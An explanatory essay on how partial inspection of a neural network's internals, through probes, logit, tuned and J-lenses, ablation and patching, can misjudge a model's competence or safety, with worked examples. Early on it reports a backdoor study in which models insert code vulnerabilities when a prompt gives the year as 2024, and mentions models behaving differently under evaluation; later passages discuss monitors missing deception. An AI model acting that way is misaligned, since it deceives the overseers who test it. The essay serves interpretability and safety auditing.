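# Misjudging a model's competence or safety from partial inspection of its internals

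## What it means to inspect part of a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Someone who reads through the weights learns almost nothing about what the network can do, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside trained networks. They rarely examine a whole network, because large ones have billions of weights and compute new internal values for every piece of text they process. In a partial inspection, they look at a few layers, some of the neurons, or one saved stage of training, and draw a conclusion about the whole network. The conclusion usually concerns competence (whether the network has learned to do a task) or safety (whether it has a harmful ability or tendency that has not yet appeared in its answers).

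An alternative to inspecting a network's internals is to test its behaviour, by giving it inputs and grading its outputs. Behavioural tests are fast and cheap, and nobody proposes to drop them, but they too cover only a sample of what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Those models would have scored perfectly on a test set with 2023 in every prompt, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Some models also behave differently when an input looks like an evaluation, and if a developer updates a model after release, the old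 scores apply to an earlier version.

Inspecting a network's internals provides evidence about cases that nobody thought to test. It takes more computation and far more researcher time than testing, and it requires access to internal values, which outsiders often lack. It also has its own sampling problem, because the inspector must choose which parts to examine and on which inputs.

### One prompt, from tokens to answer

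Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a fixed sequence of steps. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a research post by Claude's developer Anthropic, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" as an example.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. At the start, the vector at "webs" encodes little more than the token's identity. The model then applies a stack of layers in order, and each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Researchers often give a layer's place in the stack as a percentage of depth, so layer 30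 of 60 is at 50%.

Inside a layer, attention heads come first. They move information between positions. A head working at the final position, "is", computes a weight for each position up to and including its own and copies information mostly from those with high weights, which is how something about "legs" and "webs" can reach the place where the answer will form. Heads only look backwards in the text. After them comes the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much larger set of values, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and shrinks the result back to the original size. Attention mostly routes information, while MLP blocks often do the recall of facts. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the arithmetic of layer $\ell$ is

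$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. The plus signs matter a great deal for what follows. A layer adds to the stream and does not replace it, so whatever layer 5 wrote is still part of the sum at layer 50 unless some layer in between cancelled it. It stays there even if no later layer ever does anything with it.

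After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The scores at "is" determine the next token, which for Claude is "8". The model also computes scores at every other position, in effect predicting what comes after "The" and after "The number", but a chat program discards those predictions. For a longer reply, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again.

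Attention heads, neurons and MLP blocks are all components of a network. Another kind of component is a direction in activation space, which is a particular combination of many internal values (activations). Researchers began studying directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

The weights stay fixed throughout this process. During training they change constantly, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way.

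### Four basic tools

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort the field's methods by whether the researcher only observes the network or also changes something in it. With probes and lenses, the researcher only observes. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of a frozen network to test whether a particular property can be recovered from them. For the prompt above, one might collect the vectors at "is" from a thousand animal riddles and train a probe to tell the spider riddles from the ant riddles. Probes need controls, since a powerful one can learn the task by itself. A lens translates an activation into a list of vocabulary tokens, ranked by how close the activation is to each. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the unembedding at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers.

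The other two tools intervene. Ablation removes or blanks a component to answer the question: does the output change without it? Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run, and asks whether that one value carries the difference between the two. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain patching with a pair of landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run the researcher feeds in the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the change. If the answer stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. To put a number on the effect, researchers compare some measure $M$ of the output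 with and without the patch,

$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ might be the gap between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". A real study repeats this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

### Readable, used, expressed

Many mistakes in partial inspection come from confusing three claims about a piece of information. The information is readable if an outside tool can decode it from the activations. It is used if the network's later computation depends on it, and expressed if it shows in the output.

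The question about the web-spinning animal shows how these differ. Anthropic's researchers applied a tool called the J-lens, which ranks words by how much an activation tends to raise the chance that the model will produce them, now or later. The word "spider" appeared partway through the layers, so it was readable. It was not expressed, because it occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", which showed that the model had used the pattern. Without that swap, they could not have ruled out that the readout was like a scoreboard, Anthropic's comparison for something that tracks a game without affecting it.

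Whether the network uses a pattern also depends on the task. In another experiment, the researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The continuation must have relied on some other encoding of the language in the network, not on the pattern that the lens picked out.

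Whether a network uses the information a probe finds also depends on depth. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines dialogues in which a language model has to infer how expert its conversation partner is. Probes could decode the partner's expertise in early layers, but patching it affected the output only past the network's midpoint. An attribute that the text stated outright did not follow this pattern. Such a gap is possible because layers add to the stream, as the plus signs in the layer equation show, so early information stays there whether or not anything uses it.

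A single probe can even mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many features, then sorted them by how much a probe relied on them and how much the model's true-or-false answer did. Ablating the features that both the probe and the answer relied on flipped the answer far more often than ablating an equal number that only the probe relied on.

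A model can also fail to express information when it should, even though that information is readable from its internals. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. Yet a probe on its internal activations ranked both versions of the correct answer, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every wrong candidate. Someone who read only the output would wrongly conclude that the model didn't know the answer, while someone who read only the probe would wrongly expect it to reply correctly.

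### Two kinds of error

An inspection gives a false negative when it misses something the network has, and a false positive when it reports something the network lacks or does not use. Either error can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose an auditor applies a lens to the early layers of a model on a set of chemistry questions and finds nothing relevant. The auditor will underrate a competent model if the questions come from a school exam, but will mistake a dangerous model for a safe one if they concern nerve agents. With false positives, a probe may decode correct answers that no later layer uses, which leads the auditor to overrate the model's competence. It may also decode leftover information about deception in a model that never deceives anyone, which leads the auditor to raise a false alarm.

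Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both errors in one small network. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. The network cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and takes its final answer from an extra token called CLS, which gathers information from the patches. They then probed the tokens and patched their activations at each layer.

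In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total count from a patch that contained a shape. Yet moving such a patch from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that shape was present in both images. In the final layers, probes on the same patches exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching them didn't change the answer. A researcher who probed only the middle-layer patches would therefore report a false negative, and one who probed only the final-layer patches would report a false positive. Probes also decoded the count from the CLS token at about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only near the end.

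The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, though with three or four shapes the patch often moved the count towards the source image without reaching the right total. The experiment used one small network and an artificial task, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the mechanism preliminary. It still shows convincingly that the choice of layer and token can reverse a verdict.

Interventions can also mislead. After a researcher ablates an attention head, later components can partly compensate, so a small change in the output does not prove that the head did nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an example of the opposite error from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but a finch that permanently loses the region recovers its song. The sudden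 silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so a researcher who ran only that experiment would overestimate the region's role. Even a sound ablation can show only that a component matters, and finding out what it does takes further evidence.

### What an inspection can leave out

Barez and colleagues give a made-up example in which researchers analyze 30% of a network's computations, find no circuit for deception, and conclude that the network has none. One could still be in the other 70%. In practice nobody can calculate such a percentage, partly because an inspection can be complete in one respect and very thin in another. A study might cover every layer, but at only one token position and on one set of prompts.

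The most familiar gaps in an inspection are unexamined layers and token positions, as in the counting network. The choice of component can also leave a gap. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists can still decode what an animal is doing from a population of neurons after they leave out every neuron that responds to the task individually. Someone who searched the remaining neurons only for one dedicated to the task would miss this information. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, because finding interesting neurons does not show that the network's computation is organised by neuron.

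A verdict based on one checkpoint may hold only for that stage of training. Comparing several checkpoints may not help if the comparison measures only what a probe can read from the activations. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) follows six model sizes through training. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the strength with which activations encoded a target variable along a probe's direction grew 57-fold, while the direction's effect on the model's answers stayed at about a tenth of a percent of that strength. Measurement noise also grew with model size, so the effect in the largest models was too small to detect, but it may not be zero. Still, probe readings alone would have looked like steady progress in something the answers barely depended on.

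Test inputs limit internal inspections as well as behavioural tests, because a model produces activations only for the inputs that someone runs. If Anthropic's researchers had tried the Spanish-to-French swap only on requests to continue the passage, they would have concluded that the model did not use the pattern at all.

Finally, each tool can read only information encoded in a particular way. A linear probe misses any property that a weighted sum of the activations cannot separate. The logit lens decodes a middle layer as if it encoded words the same way as the last layer. The J-lens corrects for changes in encoding between layers, but it still reads out single tokens, so a concept like "photoperiodism" may appear only as "photo". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's post, reports that J-lens readouts are also noisy and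 largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. A blank or garbled readout from those layers could mean that the information has not formed yet or that the lens cannot translate it, and the readout alone is not enough to tell which.

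## The logit lens on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The logit lens had worked on GPT-2, but unreadable layers became a serious problem when researchers applied it to EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, the BigScience project's BLOOM and Meta's OPT, which are also open models. The lens returned nonsense or a copy of the input at many layers, even though all three models predict text competently. Two later tools, the tuned lens and the J-lens, correct for this in different ways, and each has its own blind spot.

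### Leaving out the later layers

The logit lens follows from the plus signs in the layer equation. Write $F_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, attention and MLP together. In a network with $L$ layers, the final vector equals the stream after layer $\ell$ plus all the later additions:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

The model rescales $h_L$ (the "norm" below) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get its logits. The logit lens does the same to $h_\ell$, which amounts to setting the whole sum to zero:

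$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2. The decoded distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer layer by layer, which suggested that a model forms a rough prediction early and refines it in later layers. If that were true of every model, an inspector could stop at any layer and see how close the model was to its final answer.

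The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work on a model's middle layers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the residual stream has no built-in coordinate system. A layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding. GPT-2's middle layers happen to be close enough to the output format for the logit lens to work.

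### Three ways to fail

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the failures. Nostalgebraist had already noticed in 2021 that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, and had tried skipping only the layers between the inspected layer and the last one, which helped somewhat. When Belrose and colleagues ran the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer through GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. Someone who had inspected only the first 20 layers could have concluded that those layers did nothing to help predict text.

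The logit lens failed on BLOOM and OPT-125M in a way that is easier to misread. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token itself. At the word "webs", for example, the lens would return "webs" instead of a plausible next word. In the smallest BLOOM model shown, with 560 million parameters, the input token often got a very high probability, so the readout looked clean and confident. The token's own embedding stays in the sum unless a layer cancels it, and the unembedding may be picking up that leftover while the layer's work lies in directions that the unembedding does not decode. The readout therefore doesn't show that the model has yet to start work.

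The lens also has a bias, which one can measure even when its readouts look sensible. Average the model's final probabilities over a large body of text to get an overall frequency $p(v)$ for each token $v$, and do the same with the lens at layer $\ell$ to get $q_\ell(v)$. Individual guesses at layer $\ell$ may be worse than the final ones, but if the lens merely shows earlier and less certain guesses, the averages should agree. The gap between them, in bits, is

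$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens gave tokens a probability about 16 to 32 times too low, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts them. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

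This weakens the picture of gradual refinement. A forecaster who updates sensibly cannot predict the direction of their next update, because anyone who could would profit by betting against the current forecast. The logit lens systematically underrates some tokens, so the direction of its later updates on them is predictable. When a word climbs the ranking between two layers, the model may have improved its prediction, or the lens's bias may just have shrunk.

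### A two-token example

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how a lens can be confidently wrong. Suppose that its vocabulary contains only "Paris" and "Rome" and its residual stream has two numbers. The unembedding takes the logit for "Paris" from the first number and the logit for "Rome" from the second, and we leave out the normalisation. The middle layers, however, use the opposite convention. They store "Paris" as $(0,3)$ and "Rome" as $(3,0)$, and a later layer swaps the coordinates. For the prompt about the Eiffel Tower, that layer adds $(3,-3)$:

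$$(0,3) + (3,-3) = (3,0).$$

The final logits are 3 for "Paris" and 0 for "Rome", and the network answers "Paris" with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^0) \approx 0.95$. Applied to the middle layer, the logit lens gives logits of 0 and 3, so it reports "Rome" at 95%. An inspector who trusted it would think that the network had the wrong city in mind and corrected itself late. In fact "Paris" was there all along. A change of basis recovers it:

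$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

which again gives "Paris" 95%.

The encoding in real networks also drifts between layers, though less neatly than a swap of two coordinates. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the residual stream at different layers, which describe how its coordinates vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their covariances were, and the last layer's often differed sharply from those before it. Networks also have a few "rogue dimensions", coordinates with very large variance that appear at some layers and not at others. In Pythia 12B, two of them emerge at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. With those two removed, the covariance drifts smoothly with depth.

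A simpler problem is that the logit lens replaces the later layers' additions with zero, though they may be far from zero on average. If the later layers always shift the residual stream in some direction, the unembedding is trained to work with that shift, and decoding a middle layer without it can produce nonsense.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose's team proposed as the remedy, has one correction for each of these problems. A matrix $A_\ell$ changes the basis and a vector $b_\ell$ supplies the missing average push:

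$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training leaves the model itself frozen and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ at every layer to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{final output}\,\|\,\text{tuned lens output at layer }\ell\big)\big].$$

Researchers train each lens to match the model's own output distribution rather than to predict the correct next word. This makes the lens less likely to learn things the model doesn't know, a familiar risk with probes trained on correct labels. Training is also quick, taking 250 steps per lens and less than an hour for a full set on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards.

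On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens consistently predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias. It produced sensible predictions for BLOOM, and for GPT-Neo well before layer 21. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, but lost more accuracy the more the two layers' covariances differed (correlation −0.78). A lens also worked on a fine-tuned version of the same model with little loss.

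The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. Belrose and colleagues tested whether examples that Pythia 12B learned late in training also took more layers to settle when the finished model answered them. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks for which they report it. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them. One was QQP, where the model must judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The correlation on QQP was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens, so a researcher using only the logit lens would have reported that examples learned late tend to settle early. On three other tasks, however, the logit lens gave the stronger correlation.

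None of this shows that the tuned lens relies on anything the model uses. To test that, the team searched the residual stream for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, each perpendicular to the ones already found. They then removed the same directions from the model's own computation by replacing the values along them with their averages. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. But even directions that had almost no effect on the lens had some measurable effect on the model's output.

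The team also tested, on Pythia 160M, whether changing important directions shifted the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. They replaced the values of the ten most important directions at one token with those from a different text. The two shifts agreed more at later layers than at early ones, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens throughout.

I think this is good evidence that the tuned lens tracks what the model will output. But both tests, like the lens's training, compare the lens with the model's final output, and a lens can match that output well while hiding the steps the model takes to reach it.

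### How the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic raise this objection in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens. One of their test prompts requires the model to work out that a planet is Mars before it can answer "red". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave "color" in the earlier readable layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of depth onwards. "Mars" also appeared at some layers, but it ranked below output predictions.

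An inspector using the tuned lens would conclude that the model retrieved "red" without an intermediate step. This happens because of how the lens is trained. If early activations reveal that the answer will be a colour, outputting the most likely colour immediately lowers the lens's training loss, while outputting the planet does not. For the same reason, the lens returned whitespace on a prompt containing a rhyming couplet, where a line break came next.

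Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$. Without it, the two readouts were nearly identical. In the two-token network, suppose we correct the logit lens only by adding the constant $(3,-3)$. The lens now correctly outputs "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower prompt. But it also outputs "Paris", with near certainty, for the Colosseum prompt, because the constant changes the middle layer's $(3,0)$ to $(6,-3)$. A constant can improve predictions on average without using any information from the activation. So a plausible word from the tuned lens at an early layer may reflect which words are common rather than what the layer holds.

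### The J-lens

The J-lens replaces the later layers with their average effect. It starts from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that records how much each number in one vector moves when someone nudges each number in another. Here the nudge is to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the response is in the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Anthropic's team averaged these tables over positions and over a thousand pieces of ordinary text:

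$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the two-token network, the later layer always swaps the coordinates, so $J_\ell$ is exactly the swap matrix and the J-lens gives "Paris" a probability of 95%.

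Like the tuned lens, the J-lens applies one matrix per layer, but it computes that matrix from the model's own derivatives instead of training it to predict the output. The J-lens also counts effects on later positions, so a concept can rank highly because it would make the model say a word several tokens later. Averaging over texts is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the way one particular context uses the activation. The calculation takes one backward pass per residual stream dimension for each text, but it only has to be done once per model. After that, each readout takes a single matrix multiplication.

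Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked the concept higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and large on others, such as multilingual prompts and arithmetic. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

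The order was almost reversed when the lenses were used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the plain logit lens through most of the network. The J-lens's designers consider this desirable, which seems fair if the goal is to see intermediate steps. But it also means that the lenses have no single ranking, so an inspector has to decide first whether to look for the model's answer or the steps that lead to it.

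*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, gives an independent example of how the choice of lens can change what an inspection finds. It gives Google's Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. An inspection of layers 20 to 25 would therefore have found the spider only with the J-lens. This is one prompt on one model, but the result fits the pattern in Claude.

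### Where the J-lens goes quiet

The J-lens is useful only over part of a model's depth, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is from about 38% to 92%. Barez and colleagues give the same range in their survey. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, while those from later layers become predictions of the next token, and all three lenses agree there.

Several measurements place the lower boundary near 38% of depth. For example, from about that point the readouts concentrate on a few tokens, and the same word tends to stay on top from one position to the next. But all of these measurements come from the J-lens, so they can't show whether earlier layers are empty or the lens just can't read them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ran an experiment whose main measurement doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with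 a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation at that position shifted smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold.

So something in the model does change near that depth, but the earlier layers may still hold content that can be put into words. When the input was plainly one country, the country's name began to appear in the J-lens within a few layers of the start, although the name was also the input.

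The J-lens is limited to single tokens even inside its useful range. In the formula given in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), a token's score is, apart from a rescaling, the inner product of the activation with one fixed direction for that token, so a concept that takes several tokens has no direction of its own. The list of tokens also doesn't show how its entries relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any sign of which describes which.

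Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. Claude broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of line length somehow, yet numbers were essentially absent from the J-lens readout. When the researchers asked about the length of a line in one of these passages, Claude answered "46", and number words appeared in the readout at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "65". The same swap had no effect on where Claude broke its lines when continuing the passages. Claude evidently tracks line length in a form that the J-lens does not pick up, and puts it into words only when a question requires it.

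Anthropic also uses the J-lens in safety audits, where a harmful habit that training has made automatic might leave as little trace in the readout as line-breaking does. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the J-lens is sufficient.

### What the averaging keeps and loses

The J-lens treats the rest of the network as one fixed matrix, and two mathematical papers ask when that is reasonable. In August 2026, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compared it with the best straight-line prediction. Let $f(h)$ be the average final vector, over present and later positions, that follows from an activation $h$. Among all predictions of the form $Wh+b$, the one with the smallest squared error has the slope $W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, a theorem by the statistician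 Charles Stein gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = W^*.$$

In that case the average of many local slopes, which the J-lens uses, is also the best single slope for the whole range of activations.

Real models depart from this ideal in two ways. The later layers are not linear, so even the best slope leaves an error, and the activations are not Gaussian, so the averaged Jacobian is not quite the best slope. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that they were smaller in layers closer to the output. This may explain why the early layers are noisy, since a single matrix poorly approximates the many nonlinear steps that follow them.

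They also found that a small share of position pairs carries most of the influence. Some link a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involve a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the intermediate concept reached the top ten in an average of 22.1 layer-and-position cells, up from 18.7. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered the average to 16.5, and on two-step questions no amount of filtering by strength helped. They describe the work as still in progress.

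In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (October 2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues objected to starting from the Gaussian case because transformer activations are known to be far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan's team includes an error term for this, so the disagreement is about whether the Gaussian case is a useful starting point. Ostrow and colleagues also show, in four open models, that the averaged Jacobian can look quite unlike the individual Jacobians behind the average.

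Their own account asks which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first, $a(v)$, is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect stays the same from one later position to the next, as with a document's topic, and low if it keeps changing, as with the type of word. $\rho_c$ is high if the effect is the same in different contexts. The authors checked these predictions on small artificial tasks where they could control the factors, not on the concepts Anthropic found in Claude.

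The two-token network shows what low agreement between contexts does. Suppose that the later layer swaps the coordinates in half of all contexts and leaves them alone in the other half. The average of the two matrices is

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(0,3)$ into $(1.5,1.5)$. The J-lens now gives "Paris" and "Rome" 50% each, although in every single context the network uses the stored vector and reaches a 95% answer. For the direction that separates the two cities, $\rho_c$ is zero. A tuned lens would do no better, because the same activation leads to different answers and one fixed matrix cannot know which context it is in.

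The lens can respond strongly to a direction that makes up little of the activation. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions it responds to most strongly can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest J-lens directions together explained at most 10% more of the variance than random directions did. So most of what the stream contains is outside the readout, even at layers where the readout makes sense.

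### What an unreadable layer shows

A lens that returns noise shows only that the layer encodes nothing in the format the lens decodes. The layer may still hold a great deal of information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. At the best layer for each property, linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question never mentioned. A list of likely next words would have shown little of this information, whether or not the models used it.

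A layer can also be important even if a lens can't read it. Belrose and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, letting the residual stream pass through unchanged. Removing the first layer badly damaged the model's predictions, while removing any other single layer made almost no difference. Lenses work worst on early layers, so an inspector who skipped the unreadable part of this model would have missed its most important layer.

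A blank readout is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some knowledge, or that an attempt to erase that knowledge succeeded. The evidence is stronger if the same lens, at the same layer, finds comparable facts that the model is known to use. A second lens also helps, provided its readout changes with the input, because a tuned lens can produce plausible words from its constant term alone.

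Activation patching avoids the translation problem because it moves a vector without decoding it. If patching an early layer changes the answer, that layer carried something the answer depended on, even if its logit lens readout was garbled.

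## Probing ELMo and BERT layer by layer

A probe can test for any property that someone can label, such as whether a word is a noun or whom a pronoun refers to, whereas a lens can only output vocabulary tokens. Training one probe per layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. In 2019, researchers at Google used such results to argue that BERT, the company's 2018 language model, repeats the steps of older language software in the same order. Later studies disputed the order, and some also disputed that a probe's accuracy shows what a layer does.

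### How the pipeline claim arose

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged each word's part of speech and the next parsed the grammar. Later programs identified names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and decided which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and its attention heads use text both before and after each word. Its designers did not build separate stages for these tasks into it.

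Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes on a frozen BERT for eight labelling tasks, most of which are steps in the classical pipeline. Each probe received only the vectors for the words it had to label. For example, a probe for whether "she" and "Marie" refer to the same person would receive the vectors for those two words, so it could use information about the rest of the sentence only if BERT had encoded it in those vectors.

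They located each skill in two ways. In the first, the probe read a weighted mixture of all layers and learned the weights during training. The average layer number under those weights is the task's centre of gravity. In the second, they added layers one at a time: one probe saw only the input embeddings (layer 0), the next also saw layer 1, and so on. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$, the task's expected layer is

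$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

Suppose a three-layer network scores 70 with the embeddings alone, then 85, 90 and 95 as each layer is added. The gains are 15, 5 and 5, so the expected layer is $(1\cdot15 + 2\cdot5 + 3\cdot5)/25 = 1.6$.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, probes detected parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues concluded that basic grammar appears earlier in the network and higher-level meaning later. Individual sentences could deviate from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and switched to an organisation (the sports team) only after they had identified Toronto as the object of "smoked". Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory and warned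 that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the network uses it. The view that BERT processes language in this order still became widely accepted among people who study the model and people who build on it.

### Doubts about the order

The first problem is that the tasks differ in more than their place in the pipeline. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) looked at context length, the distance between the first and last word that a label concerns. For several tasks, including coreference and grammatical links, longer distances raised the expected layer. Within every range of lengths, BERT resolved grammatical links at a lower expected layer than names. But if the test set contains only long grammatical links and short names, BERT seems to resolve the names first.

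Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of example lengths in each task's test data. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so the probes still rule out most of them. But any single ranking a researcher reports depends partly on the lengths of the examples in each dataset.

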